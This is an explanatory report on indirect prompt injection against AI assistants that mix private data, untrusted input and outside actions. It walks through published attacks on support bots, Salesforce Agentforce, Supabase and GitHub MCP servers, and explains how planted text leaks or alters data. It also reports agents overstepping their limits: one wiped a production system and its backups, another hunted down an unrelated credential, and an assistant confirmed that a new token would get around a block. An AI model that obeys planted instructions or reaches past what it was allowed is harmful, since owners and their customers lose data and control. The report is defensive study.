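# AI assistants that combine private data, untrusted input and external actions: common deployments and how each can be hijacked

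## How an assistant turns a stranger's text into an action

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that continue a text one fragment at a time. Companies now build them into assistants that do a range of jobs. A support assistant reads customers' messages and looks up their orders, and a coding agent reads bug reports and edits the software. Others summarize meetings, or search a worker's mail and files and draft replies. To be useful, such an assistant usually has to read material that other people wrote, access records that those people cannot see, and take actions such as sending a message or changing a file.

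A person with no account on the system can put an instruction in text that the assistant will later read, and have the assistant carry it out with the access of whoever it works for. This is called *prompt injection*, because the model obeys an instruction in text that it was only supposed to work on. The injection is *indirect* when the text comes from content the assistant fetches, such as a web page or an email, rather than from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has an LLM score job applications. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's software hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him for interview, and the system approves him.

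### From a prompt to a tool call

A language model can only produce text. The software around it supplies its input and acts on some of its output. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes this exchange in five steps. The developer's application sends the model a request with a list of tools, which are functions such as looking up an account or issuing a refund. The model returns a *tool call*, which is structured text that names one of the functions and fills in its arguments. The application runs the function. It then sends a second request containing everything from before plus the function's output, and the model either answers in words or produces another call. This can repeat for as many calls as the task requires. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same division of labour for the Claude models, in which the model emits a request and code belonging to the developer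 or to Anthropic performs the operation.

A function that opens a mailbox or issues a refund must show the mail server or payment system that it is allowed to. It normally presents an access token, a stored credential whose *scope* is the set of data and actions it permits. The token is the same whether the call began with something the user wanted or with a sentence in somebody else's email, so the call's origin makes no difference when the server checks the token.

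Developers supply text to the model as separate labelled messages: one for their own standing instructions (the "system" message), one for the user's request and one for each tool result. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a software library that runs such models, explains that the library converts these messages into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments on which a model works. Special control tokens mark where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins, but a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens". OpenAI's system inserts tool descriptions into the system message, and a tool's result typically comes back as a string for the model to interpret. Once an assistant has opened an email, the developer's rules, the user's question and the stranger's message are all part of the same sequence.

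### Why the model cannot reliably tell whose instruction it reads

LLMs are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, and Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the problem to this same trait. The models follow instructions from any source and cannot reliably rank them by origin once all the text is in one sequence. Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database executes them.

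David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection has become dangerous, because SQL injection can be prevented. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer who uses parameterised queries can guarantee that nothing a visitor types will run as a command. An LLM has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can mark some passages as data, or train the model to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, but in his view they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He expects that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be.

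Control tokens record who is speaking, but a model can still attribute text to a different speaker. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activations which speaker it attributes a piece of text to. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different role labels, so the probes could learn only what the labels contribute. They then wrapped text from real users in the label for tool output. The probes still classified it as user text, with an average probability of 76 to 88 percent across four models, and never gave tool output more than 20 percent.

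A further experiment linked the misperception to the success of attacks. The team made 1,000 attempts to have an agent upload a private file, keeping the planted command fixed and varying only the text around it. The success rate rose from 2 percent when the probes registered the command as least user-like to 70 percent when they registered it as most user-like. Ye and colleagues conclude that models infer the speaker from how a text sounds. The probes ran on open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the largest commercial models represent speakers in the same way.

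Not every injection works. In another of the team's tests, ordinary injections succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of attempts against most models. The same command succeeded in 56 to 70 percent of attempts once the researchers added text in a style that the models treat as trustworthy. This suggests that the models had learned to recognize familiar attacks but not to recognize when text comes from a stranger.

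*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) offered a formal definition of the separation between instructions and data, and a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone, though only for models that answer a single request. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026) still counted the lack of reliable separation as a basic weakness of current models. It found that training a model to give trusted instructions more weight lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, and that researchers had evaluated such training mainly on models outside real agents. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) goes further, arguing that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow of information looks legitimate.

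Prompt injection differs from *jailbreaking*, though people often confuse the two, as Willison (2024) complained. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, which distinguish the attacks by their target. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters inside the model itself. Prompt injection attacks an application built on the model, and is possible only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. The user is the attacker in a typical jailbreak, whereas in the indirect injections that threaten assistants, the attacker is a third party, as OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses, and the user is usually the victim.

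Developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, Willison notes, tend to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model maker rather than a problem of their own. The confusion also leads people to expect too much of safety training. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon has learned to recognize a harmful request, but an injected request can look harmless. Forwarding an email, for example, is a normal task for an email assistant. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. They rely on a plausible pretext, which leaves a filter with no telltale phrase to catch.

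### The confused deputy

This fault is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which gave it its name, describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could give the compiler, a program that translates source code, the name of a file for its debugging output. Staff had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

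Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the company, with no way to specify which it was using for a given request. His colleagues first added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A customer would then give the compiler a capability for his output file, and could only give it capabilities he already held.

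An assistant that acts on injected text is a confused deputy in this sense, and David C adds that it is "inherently confusable". In Hardy's compiler, the customer's file name came in at an identifiable place in the code, where engineers could put a check or a capability. In an assistant, any sentence in the sequence may influence the next tool call. David C therefore advises planning for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading mail from a stranger would then have only the powers one would give to a stranger.

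### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

In June 2025 Willison proposed a checklist for recognizing a dangerous design before anyone attacks it. It has three conditions, which he named the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an assistant combines all three, an attacker can have it fetch the private data and send it out, which is called *exfiltration*.

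An assistant meets the third condition if it has an *outbound channel*, meaning any way to send data to an outsider. Tools that send email provide one, as does anything that makes a web request, even just to load an image, because the requested address can carry data to whoever runs the server. A link can do the same if the user clicks it. When researchers reported such attacks on commercial products, the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel and leaving the model just as susceptible. These fixes protect people who use a product as shipped, but do little for those who assemble their own assistant through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. Each tool they add may supply a missing condition, and a single tool can supply all three, as the MCP connector for the code-hosting site GitHub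 did.

The trifecta describes only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) builds on it and widens the third condition. It names three properties: [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs, [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state includes actions such as deletions, purchases and edits. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session (one continuous context window) until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

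Some tasks need private data, untrusted input and external actions together. For these, Meta states that the agent should not operate autonomously and "at a minimum requires supervision", through human approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an imaginary Email-Bot. Its developers can restrict it to mail from trusted senders, which removes untrusted input. They can run it in a test environment with no real data, which removes private data. They can also let it send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which removes unrestricted external action. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. For instance, it can browse the web first, then gain access to internal systems after a one-way switch that disables communication. Meta does not present the rule as sufficient protection, and notes that users may blindly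 confirm a warning.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covered more than data theft, but he later objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every overlap of two properties "safe". He pointed out that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even when no private data is involved. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B could still write and communicate freely, but only where nothing important was at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

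Ayzenberg's reading fits the published wording of B and answers the objection, but it has a drawback. If every system that matters counts as sensitive, then an agent that can do anything consequential in response to a stranger's text already has all three properties. For such agents, the rule only requires supervision, and the main difficulty is deciding which systems matter. A developer who reads B as only "private data" will approve an agent that can delete public records on an outsider's instructions.

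The boundaries of other categories are unclear too. In published notes on *Agents Rule of Two*, a practitioner asks how Email-Bot is supposed to distinguish untrusted spam from sensitive private mail when both sit in one inbox. The practitioner also asks whether changing state includes changing the agent's own stored notes. The second question affects how to interpret the words "within a session". Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive warn that an injection saved to an agent's memory can influence later, unrelated interactions, in a paper on Google's approach that Willison (2025) quotes at length in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*. The untrusted text then arrives in a new session as one of the agent's own notes.

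### Leak paths and tampering paths

Counting properties is a quick screen. To see what an outsider could do with a particular assistant, it helps to ask three more specific questions: who can write each input, whose authority the assistant uses, and who can see or be affected by each output. Course slides from UT Austin, which credit OpenAI with the framing, similarly describe every attack as an untrusted source paired with a dangerous "sink", such as a shell or a network connection. The question about authority comes from Hardy's story. It matters because hijacking an assistant is only worthwhile if the outsider could not have sent the email, issued the refund or changed the code himself.

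The answers show whether there is an *injection path*, a route from text an outsider can write to an action or disclosure that the outsider could not have caused alone. There are two kinds, which correspond closely to the two main risks in the Google paper: disclosure of sensitive data and rogue actions. A *leak path* exists when, in one session, an assistant takes in text that an outsider wrote, can reach data that the outsider cannot read, and produces output that the outsider can observe. A *tampering path* exists when an assistant takes in text that an outsider wrote and can take an action that the outsider could not, even if no private data is involved.

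In a hypothetical case, Mara manages rented flats and connects an assistant to her work mailbox with a token that lets it read all her mail and send new messages. A stranger emails her what looks like a plumber's quote. Further down, the email contains a request, written as if it came from Mara, to send a tenant's bank details to an outside address.

On Tuesday morning Mara asks which messages need a reply. The software joins the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the mail tools and her question into one sequence, and the model produces a call to fetch unread mail. The software runs the call with Mara's token and appends the results, including the quote. Nothing has gone wrong yet, because Mara asked for her mail to be read. But if the model treats the planted paragraph as her request, it next produces a call to search the mailbox for bank details. The mail server accepts this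 call because Mara is entitled to search her own mail, and the software adds the tenant's message to the sequence. A third call sends the message's contents to the stranger. The model then lists the messages that need a reply, as Mara asked, and she may never learn about the other calls unless she checks her sent folder.

This is a leak path because anyone with Mara's address can write the input, the assistant searches with her authority, and the stranger can read what it sends. If the software held every outgoing message for her approval, she could stop the leak at the third call, but only if she read the draft before approving it. Removing the sending tool might not be enough, because if the assistant's window loads images from the web, an image address could carry the bank details out.

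Suppose the stranger already knows the tenant's email address, and the planted paragraph contains only an instruction to send the tenant a short message saying to pay next month's rent into a different account. The assistant doesn't need to search for anything. The stranger could have emailed the tenant himself, but the tenant has good reason to trust a message from Mara's mailbox. This is a tampering path. A filter that checked outgoing mail for Mara's private data would let the message through because it contains none.

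## Support assistants that read customer messages and hold company records

A support assistant's job is to answer messages from strangers. The company connects it to a chat window, an inbox or a web form, gives it customers' records so that it can answer questions about orders, and often lets it change bookings or issue refunds. It therefore handles both private data and untrusted text from the start. Its replies are also an outbound channel, because the person who wrote in can read them.

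### What goes into a support prompt

When a customer of an online shop writes that her kettle arrived broken, the model receives much more than that sentence. The shop's software starts with the operator's instructions, which set out the refund policy and tell the model not to discuss other customers. It adds the customer's record, which includes her name, address, past orders and any staff notes. It may also add the earlier part of the chat and older tickets, so that she doesn't have to explain everything again. As the model makes tool calls, the software adds their results, such as the courier's tracking entry for the parcel.

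The company's own instructions are the only part of this whose wording it fully controls. The customer typed her name and delivery notes into the record and wrote about half of the history. Even a tool result can contain an outsider's words, for example if the courier passes on a comment from whoever accepted the parcel.

The support history is the easiest part of the assistant's input to forge. In a live chat, the software can label each message with its speaker for the model, but old tickets may arrive as one block of text, where only the names at the start of lines show who said what. A customer could end a complaint with a new line that begins with a support manager's name and says the manager has approved a refund. Staff who open the ticket on screen can see that the line is part of the customer's message, but once the software pastes the ticket into the prompt as plain text, the line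 looks like a real entry by the manager. Email threads have the same weakness because customers can edit the messages quoted below their replies, including those from staff.

If a developer pastes the record and the history into the system message, next to the operator's instructions, the customer's words get the label that should carry the most authority. A developer may also have a model summarize long histories to save space. If the summary repeats the forged approval as fact, the claim appears in the next prompt as the company's own text, with no indication of who made it.

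Developers can instead take each speaker's name from the database and send every old message separately under the right label. This makes clear who wrote each message, but given Ye and colleagues' findings, a sentence in a manager's voice may still influence the assistant when labeled as a customer's. It is safer for the refund software to look up the approval in company records that customers cannot write to.

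### When the customer attacks the bot that answers him

A customer can send malicious instructions directly to the bot answering him, or leave them in a form or ticket for an employee's assistant to read later. If he attacks the bot directly, he is its user, so he can read each reply and adjust his next attempt. The bot works with the company's access, so the victims are the company and its other customers.

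The security firm Zenity demonstrated this on a simplified replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without programming. Microsoft had published a video about the original agent in October 2024. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes the replica, which started whenever an email arrived in a certain inbox. It could check a file listing which employee handled which customer account, send email, and query customer records in Salesforce, a widely used system for managing customer relationships.

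Zenity's researchers first wrote to the agent as outsiders and got it to email them the names of its files and tools. Their next message asked for the contents of a file by name, and the agent sent back all of the file's roughly ten rows. Another message told the agent how to use its Salesforce tool, and it replied with dozens of customer records, as many as fitted into one email. No employee had to click or approve anything. The researchers attacked only their own replica, so the work shows what such a design permits, not that McKinsey lost any data.

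Zenity reported the attack to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 bounty. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests indicated that it was mainly a classifier that blocks injected prompts before they reach the agent. The original messages no longer work. Zenity argues that other wordings would, though the article doesn't demonstrate one. It also recommends that anyone who sets up an agent to read an inbox specify which addresses can trigger it. This is simple for an internal agent, but a public support address has to accept mail from strangers.

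The security company Tenable ran a similar test with a travel-booking agent, also built in Copilot Studio. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* reports that the researchers filled the agent with dummy customer data and used a simple prompt injection to get past its safeguards. The agent disclosed several customers' records, including credit card details, and changed the price of a trip to $0.

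Attackers reached real victims in 2026 through Meta's support assistant for Instagram. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that Meta had announced in March that it was extending AI support, including the ability to reset passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. Attackers found they could ask the assistant to link someone else's account to an email address they controlled. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official briefly displayed pro-Iranian images and messages.

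Meta then notified the attorney general of Maine that the breach covered 20,225 accounts, a number Whittaker (2026) first reported in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. The attacks began around 17 April, and Meta discovered them on 31 May. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta treats the figure as an upper bound because some requests may have come from the accounts' owners. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected users who had switched it on.

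It is debatable whether this was prompt injection. Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified, since the attackers had just asked for something the bot had the power to do. In Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), Meta's lawyer says the AI tool worked as intended and blames a bug in a separate code path, which sent a password reset link to the address in the request without checking that it matched the one on file. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the links and promised to repair the check before relaunching.

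Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, doubted that this would be enough. He expected Meta to have blocked this tactic, but wrote that the many others "cannot be blocked as a class". His warning is fair for any decision left to the model. According to Meta, though, the missing safeguard was an ordinary comparison of two addresses, and code that compares them returns the same result however persuasive the request is. This tampering path therefore has a simple remedy, as long as the software always runs the comparison before it sends a link.

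### When the message waits for an employee

An outsider who plants text in a company's records never talks to the assistant that will read it, so he has to guess what an employee will ask and find a way to get the answer back. But the assistant may have far wider access than a public chatbot, and the text can sit unnoticed until an employee's question leads the assistant to retrieve it.

ForcedLeak, which the security company Noma Security disclosed on 25 September 2025, is a well-documented example. It affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Companies that use Salesforce can put a Web-to-Lead form on their websites, where visitors leave contact details and describe what they want. The form creates a "lead", a record of a possible customer, in the same database as the company's other leads. It is meant for strangers and requires no account.

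Noma's write-up, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a forum under the title *ForcedLeak*, describes how the team built the attack. The researchers first asked the agent about mixing colours. It answered, which they took as a sign that it would accept requests unrelated to sales. Then they compared the form's fields. The name and company fields hold between 40 and 80 characters, too few for detailed instructions, but the description field holds 42,000.

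The text the researchers entered in the form looked like a list of questions from a prospect. It included a request for the email addresses of the company's other leads, followed by an instruction to include a picture whose web address contained the answer. The text had no effect until an employee, played by the researchers, later asked the agent to look up this lead, answer the lead's questions and draft a reply. The agent searched the database with its own access and wrote a message containing the picture's address. When the employee's browser tried to load the picture, it sent that address, including the leads' details, to a server that Noma controlled.

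The browser should have refused to load anything from Noma's server, because Salesforce's pages had a *content security policy*, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images and other material. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5, so the browser treated Noma's server as an approved source. The write-up calls this step essential to the attack. This mistake is easy to make, because the list stays correct only while the company controls every domain on it. The published list also included whole domains belonging to large hosting services, where outsiders may be able to rent space, so renewing the expired domain might not have made the list safe.

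Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and changed Agentforce so that agents can send output only to addresses on a trusted list. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) quotes the company's alert, which describes the list as a control on data leaving "after a successful prompt injection". Salesforce thus restricted where agents can send output on the assumption that prompt injection would sometimes still succeed.

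Noma rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity but did not describe any theft from a real company. Its demonstration also depended on the employee telling the agent to answer whatever the lead had asked, which made requests in the description field part of the task. The planted text would have been less likely to work if the employee had asked only for the lead's telephone number, and Noma did not report how often the attack worked with other questions. Still, a sales team might well ask an assistant to answer a lead's questions, and an attacker can submit many forms.

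The trusted-address list does not prevent tampering with records, because data that stays inside the company's own database never passes a check on outgoing addresses. In August 2025, a month before Noma's disclosure, Zenity presented an attack on Salesforce's Einstein assistant that began with two other public entry points, which turn web forms and emails into support cases. Zenity's *Zero-Click Attacks* explains that the planted instructions stay inactive in the records until an employee's question brings them into Einstein's context, where they can make the assistant corrupt or alter records. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, one result was the rerouting of customer contacts.

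The lead form may have remained vulnerable after ForcedLeak. According to Claw Times, which relays other outlets' reporting, Capsule Security found that text in a public lead form could again hijack an Agentforce agent and make it retrieve customer data. Capsule called the flaw PipeLeak.

### When the ticket itself carries the data out

ForcedLeak needed an image and a neglected domain because the attacker could not see the employee's screen. But customers can usually see their own support tickets, so an assistant that can write to a ticket can reveal data to them there.

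General Analysis, a security research group, demonstrated this in 2025 using Supabase, a database service popular with small software teams. Supabase publishes an MCP server, a program that lets an assistant run database queries. In the scenario, a company keeps its support tickets and messages in a Supabase database, along with a table of integration tokens, the secret keys its software uses to log in to other services. A developer using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, asks the agent to list the latest tickets.

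Willison (2025) quotes the group's write-up on what goes wrong. Supabase supports row-level security, database rules that decide which rows each user may see, so a customer who logs in to the company's website sees only his own tickets. But the developer's agent connects through `service_role`, a role that those rules do not restrict. An attacker submits a ticket containing instructions for the agent. When the agent reads the ticket, it may follow them and copy the contents of the token table into the ticket's thread as a new message. The attacker then opens his ticket and reads the tokens.

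The database accepts every query in this chain from that role. The attacker needs no image, link or outside server, because the support system delivers the stolen data as it would any other reply. The attacker does need some knowledge of the company. According to Tansive, an open-source project whose developer built a defence against the attack, the attacker in the scenario knew that support staff used Supabase's server.

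Supabase responded in September 2025 with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, which states that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It also disputes that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, arguing that the database enforces the rules throughout. Yet it concedes that the server may run with higher privilege and did so in this case. This differs little from General Analysis's account, which said that the role bypasses the rules, since enforcing a rule gives no protection against a role that is exempt from it.

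Supabase's server already wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to obey commands in the results, and engineers tested this on weaker models, which are easier to fool. They also experimented with language models that flag dangerous content. The company reports that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it.

Supabase puts more emphasis on keeping agents away from production data (the live database with real customers in it) and giving them a copy with invented or anonymized records. An agent working on a copy can help write software but cannot tell a developer what customers complained about this morning, which was the question in the demonstration. It also acknowledges that many people who build software with AI assistance work alone on a live database with no separate copy.

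Read-only mode, which prevents the agent from changing the database, is less restrictive. Willison points out that it removes the attacker's way of receiving the data, since the agent can no longer write to the ticket. The agent can still read the keys, however, and could send them out through any other tool the developer connects. Supabase still calls prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode.

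In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks demonstrated the same route through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's commercial help desk, where a company's customers or other outsiders file tickets. Atlassian had recently released an MCP server that lets assistants summarize work and create items in its products. In the demonstration (Cato Networks, 2025), an outsider files a ticket containing planted instructions, and an employee then uses an AI action on it. The assistant carries out the instructions with the employee's privileges, so Cato concluded that the outsider was using the employee as a proxy. The assistant either copies internal data into the outsider's ticket or alters data in the company's system.

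Cato presented this as a proof of concept and did not claim that anyone had been attacked this way. Atlassian has warned customers who connect assistants through MCP that AI models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions". The warning is accurate but hard to act on, because to use the assistant safely on a long ticket, an employee would first have to do the reading it was meant to save him.

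### Whose access the bot uses

Most of these assistants could read far more than their task required. An attacker can exploit that access alone, according to *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* (Alger, 2026), which reports on research by Noma into what it calls Workflow Identity Hijacking. An outsider sends an ordinary-looking request to a support inbox or web form, and the automated process behind it acts with its own login to the company's systems, so the attacker does not need to trick the model.

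A narrower login limits what a support bot can read and do, even when the model and its instructions stay the same. For example, a hypothetical shop has 50,000 customers and a refund bot. In the first version, the bot uses a service account, a login that belongs to the software rather than a person. Its token can read all 50,000 records and refund any order to any card. In the second version, the shop's website issues a new token when a customer logs in. This token can read only that customer's record and refund only that customer's orders, and only to the card that paid for them.

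Owen, a dishonest customer, has one order, for £60. He types text that the model mistakes for a note from the shop's management.

| What Owen tries | Service-wide token | Customer-bound token |
|---|---|---|
| Read other customers' records | Can succeed, for up to 50,000 people | The server refuses |
| Have someone else's order refunded to his card | Can succeed | The server refuses |
| Get £60 back for goods he received | Can succeed | Can succeed |
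| Read staff notes about himself | Can succeed | Can succeed, unless the token excludes the notes |

With the service-wide token, only the model's judgement keeps Owen from the other records. Zenity estimated that its replica could leak about 100 rows in one email. At that rate, Owen would need 500 replies to copy the whole customer list. With the customer-bound token, Owen may still trick the model into requesting another customer's record, but the server checks the request against the token and returns an error.

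Owen's token can't prevent an undeserved refund, because it has to permit a refund on his order in case his parcel really does arrive broken, and it carries no information about whether he is telling the truth. If 200 customers learn the trick, each with a £60 order, the shop loses £12,000. The shop can limit the loss with rules in the refund software. If the software pays at most £20 automatically, and only once per customer, the same 200 people can take £4,000 before staff review their claims. But honest customers with larger claims then have to wait for that review, so the shop has to accept either more fraud or more delay. It had the same choice with human agents, but a wording that tricks the bot can spread among customers in a day.

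An attacker can also use a customer-bound token against the customer. Suppose the shop lets independent sellers post messages to a buyer's order page, and the bot can reply to them. A seller could post instructions there that make the bot send him the buyer's home address or cancel her return request. The bot would be using her token, which permits both actions. Binding the token to one customer only limits the damage to one customer at a time.

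The protection also depends on how the software decides who the customer is. If the bot asks for an email address in the chat and gets a token for the address's owner, Owen can give someone else's address. ServiceNow, which sells software for company help desks, had such a flaw in its Virtual Agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* reports that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found in October 2025 that the product linked accounts based on an email address and a secret written into the software. An attacker who knew only a target's email address could impersonate that person, even an administrator, and run AI agents with the target's privileges. The system correctly checked the impersonated user's permissions but did not verify who was making the request. In the shop, the token should therefore come from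 the website's login, and nothing Owen types in the chat should be able to change it.

Employees' assistants are harder to restrict, because an employee may legitimately read thousands of records. A company can still limit the token to the case the employee is working on. If the agent in ForcedLeak could have read only the lead that the employee named, the planted text could have made it send the attacker little more than what he had typed into the form. This limit would not work for an employee who asks which of this month's leads look most promising, because the assistant must read all of them together, and any of them may contain planted text.

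In the Supabase demonstration, the developer asked the agent for a list of recent tickets. A database role limited to the ticket and message tables would have allowed this and kept the secret keys out of reach. It would not have protected other customers' tickets, because the agent had to read them to make the list. If the agent could also write to the attacker's ticket, it could have copied the other customers' tickets there.

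## Coding agents that read issues under a developer's account

On GitHub, a project's files and their history make up a *repository*. The project also has a list of *issues*, where people, including strangers, report faults or ask for features. A developer can ask an agent to look at the open issues. The agent uses the developer's login to fetch them and read the code they concern. It may then propose a fix in a *pull request*, a set of changes that others can inspect and comment on before the project accepts it.

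Any GitHub user can open an issue in a public repository. Maintainers want this because most of the people who run into bugs are strangers to them. One proposal for GitHub's MCP server would show an agent only issues and comments from users with *push* access, the right to change the repository's code. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP with no obvious fix* calls this interesting but crude, since it would hide many useful contributions. The restricted agent could still help a team with its own to-do list, but it would miss the outside reports that a public tracker mainly exists to collect.

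### What the developer's login opens

Suppose that Ines, a developer, maintains a small public library in her spare time and works on her employer's private software during the week, all from one GitHub account. To connect an agent, she gives it an access token. If she creates a single token for everything, the agent can read and push to the library, her private projects and her employer's repositories. Whoever controls the agent can then read unreleased code in one repository and change code in another.

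An agent that runs on her laptop gets more than the token, because it can also run shell commands, which the operating system treats as hers. Docker, which sells isolated environments for agents, says in its series *Coding Agent Horror Stories* that the agent runs with the developer's file permissions and credentials, with nothing between the model's decision and the shell. Many of those credentials are easy for programs to find because they are stored in configuration files or in *environment variables*, named values that the operating system passes to the programs a user starts.

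Malware gives an idea of how many secrets a developer's machine can hold. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* analyses Shai-Hulud, a series of real attacks on developers' machines. Its code checks more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths for secrets, including keys for Amazon's cloud, keys for logging in to remote servers, database credentials and wallet files. An agent that Ines starts can read the same variables and files.

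An agent with a cloud key can damage a running business. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* recounts how a coding agent at PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies, wiped the production system and its backups in nine seconds, with no attacker involved. NHI Management Group's *AI agent secret sprawl exposes the real failure in runtime access* analyses an incident with the same outcome, in which the agent hit a credential error, searched its workspace for a usable token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. An attacker could plant an instruction that makes an agent carry out the same search.

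### From a public issue to private repositories

The best-known demonstration of this injection path dates from 26 May 2025. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private ones with personal projects and information about the owner. They connected this account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, through GitHub's official MCP server (Invariant Labs, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025).

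They then posted an issue in the Pacman repository, as any GitHub user could have done. In it, they asked, in effect, for a public description of the game's author that drew on the author's other repositories.

Next, playing the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues in the public repository. The request did not mention the private repositories. The model called the tool that lists issues, which brought the planted text into its context. It then called tools to read the private repositories, and GitHub returned their contents because the token belonged to the owner. Finally, it opened a pull request in the Pacman repository that contained the name of a private project, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. Anyone can read a pull request in a public repository, so the attacker could get this information by visiting the page.

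Claude Desktop by default asks the user to confirm each tool call, which would have given an attentive owner a chance to stop the agent from reading private data or opening the pull request. Invariant expects many users to miss both actions because they choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does. That is understandable when most requests are harmless, but the standing permission also covers actions prompted by the stranger's issue.

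The write-up shows the attack succeeding in one conversation but gives no success rate. Invariant also reports that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed the malicious issue. Invariant was promoting its own security tools at the time, but the finding is consistent with the attack's wording, which resembled an ordinary, though intrusive, feature request.

### Why GitHub could not patch the server

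The owner's token permitted every tool call in the demonstration. Ines might make the same calls herself when she moves a useful function from a private project into her library. Invariant therefore concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, and that any agent using the server was exposed, whichever model it ran on.

The security company Cyata found three flaws in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, the version-control program on which GitHub is built. As in the GitHub case, attackers could exploit these by planting text in an issue or a README, the file that introduces a repository. But here the server allowed actions that its own rules should have prevented. For example, it could open repositories outside the list the user had permitted, and it passed unchecked text to Git's command line. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server*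 reports that Anthropic released patches in December 2025 and removed one tool. A patched server can reject such requests even from a hijacked model. That would not have stopped the GitHub attack, which used only permitted requests.

Invariant instead proposed that the software running the agent limit each session to one repository. The software compares each repository call with the earlier ones and blocks it if the repository or its owner differs. In the demonstration, listing the Pacman issues would have tied the session to Pacman, and the first attempt to open a private repository would have failed even though the model was already following the malicious issue's instructions. In terms of the Agents Rule of Two, the limit removes sensitive access, at least to other repositories, from a session that begins with a public issue.

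Ines could get similar protection from a token that covers only her library, because GitHub itself would block access to everything else. Invariant recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, but it considers token permissions rigid and promotes its own software for enforcing the session rule. The rule is more convenient, because Ines can change projects by starting a new session instead of creating and maintaining a separate token for each project. With either method, she can no longer ask one agent to change the library and then update her employer's application to match.

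Neither measure stops a planted issue from causing the agent to weaken the library's code under Ines's name. Everyone who installs the next version would then receive the change. The session rule also covers only the tool calls on its list. An agent with a shell may find a copy of the private code on the laptop, or another credential that gives access to it.

The security company NordLayer observed an employee doing something similar without malice, according to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*. The company's MCP connection appeared to block an AI assistant from accessing Confluence, its documentation system. The employee asked whether a new API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

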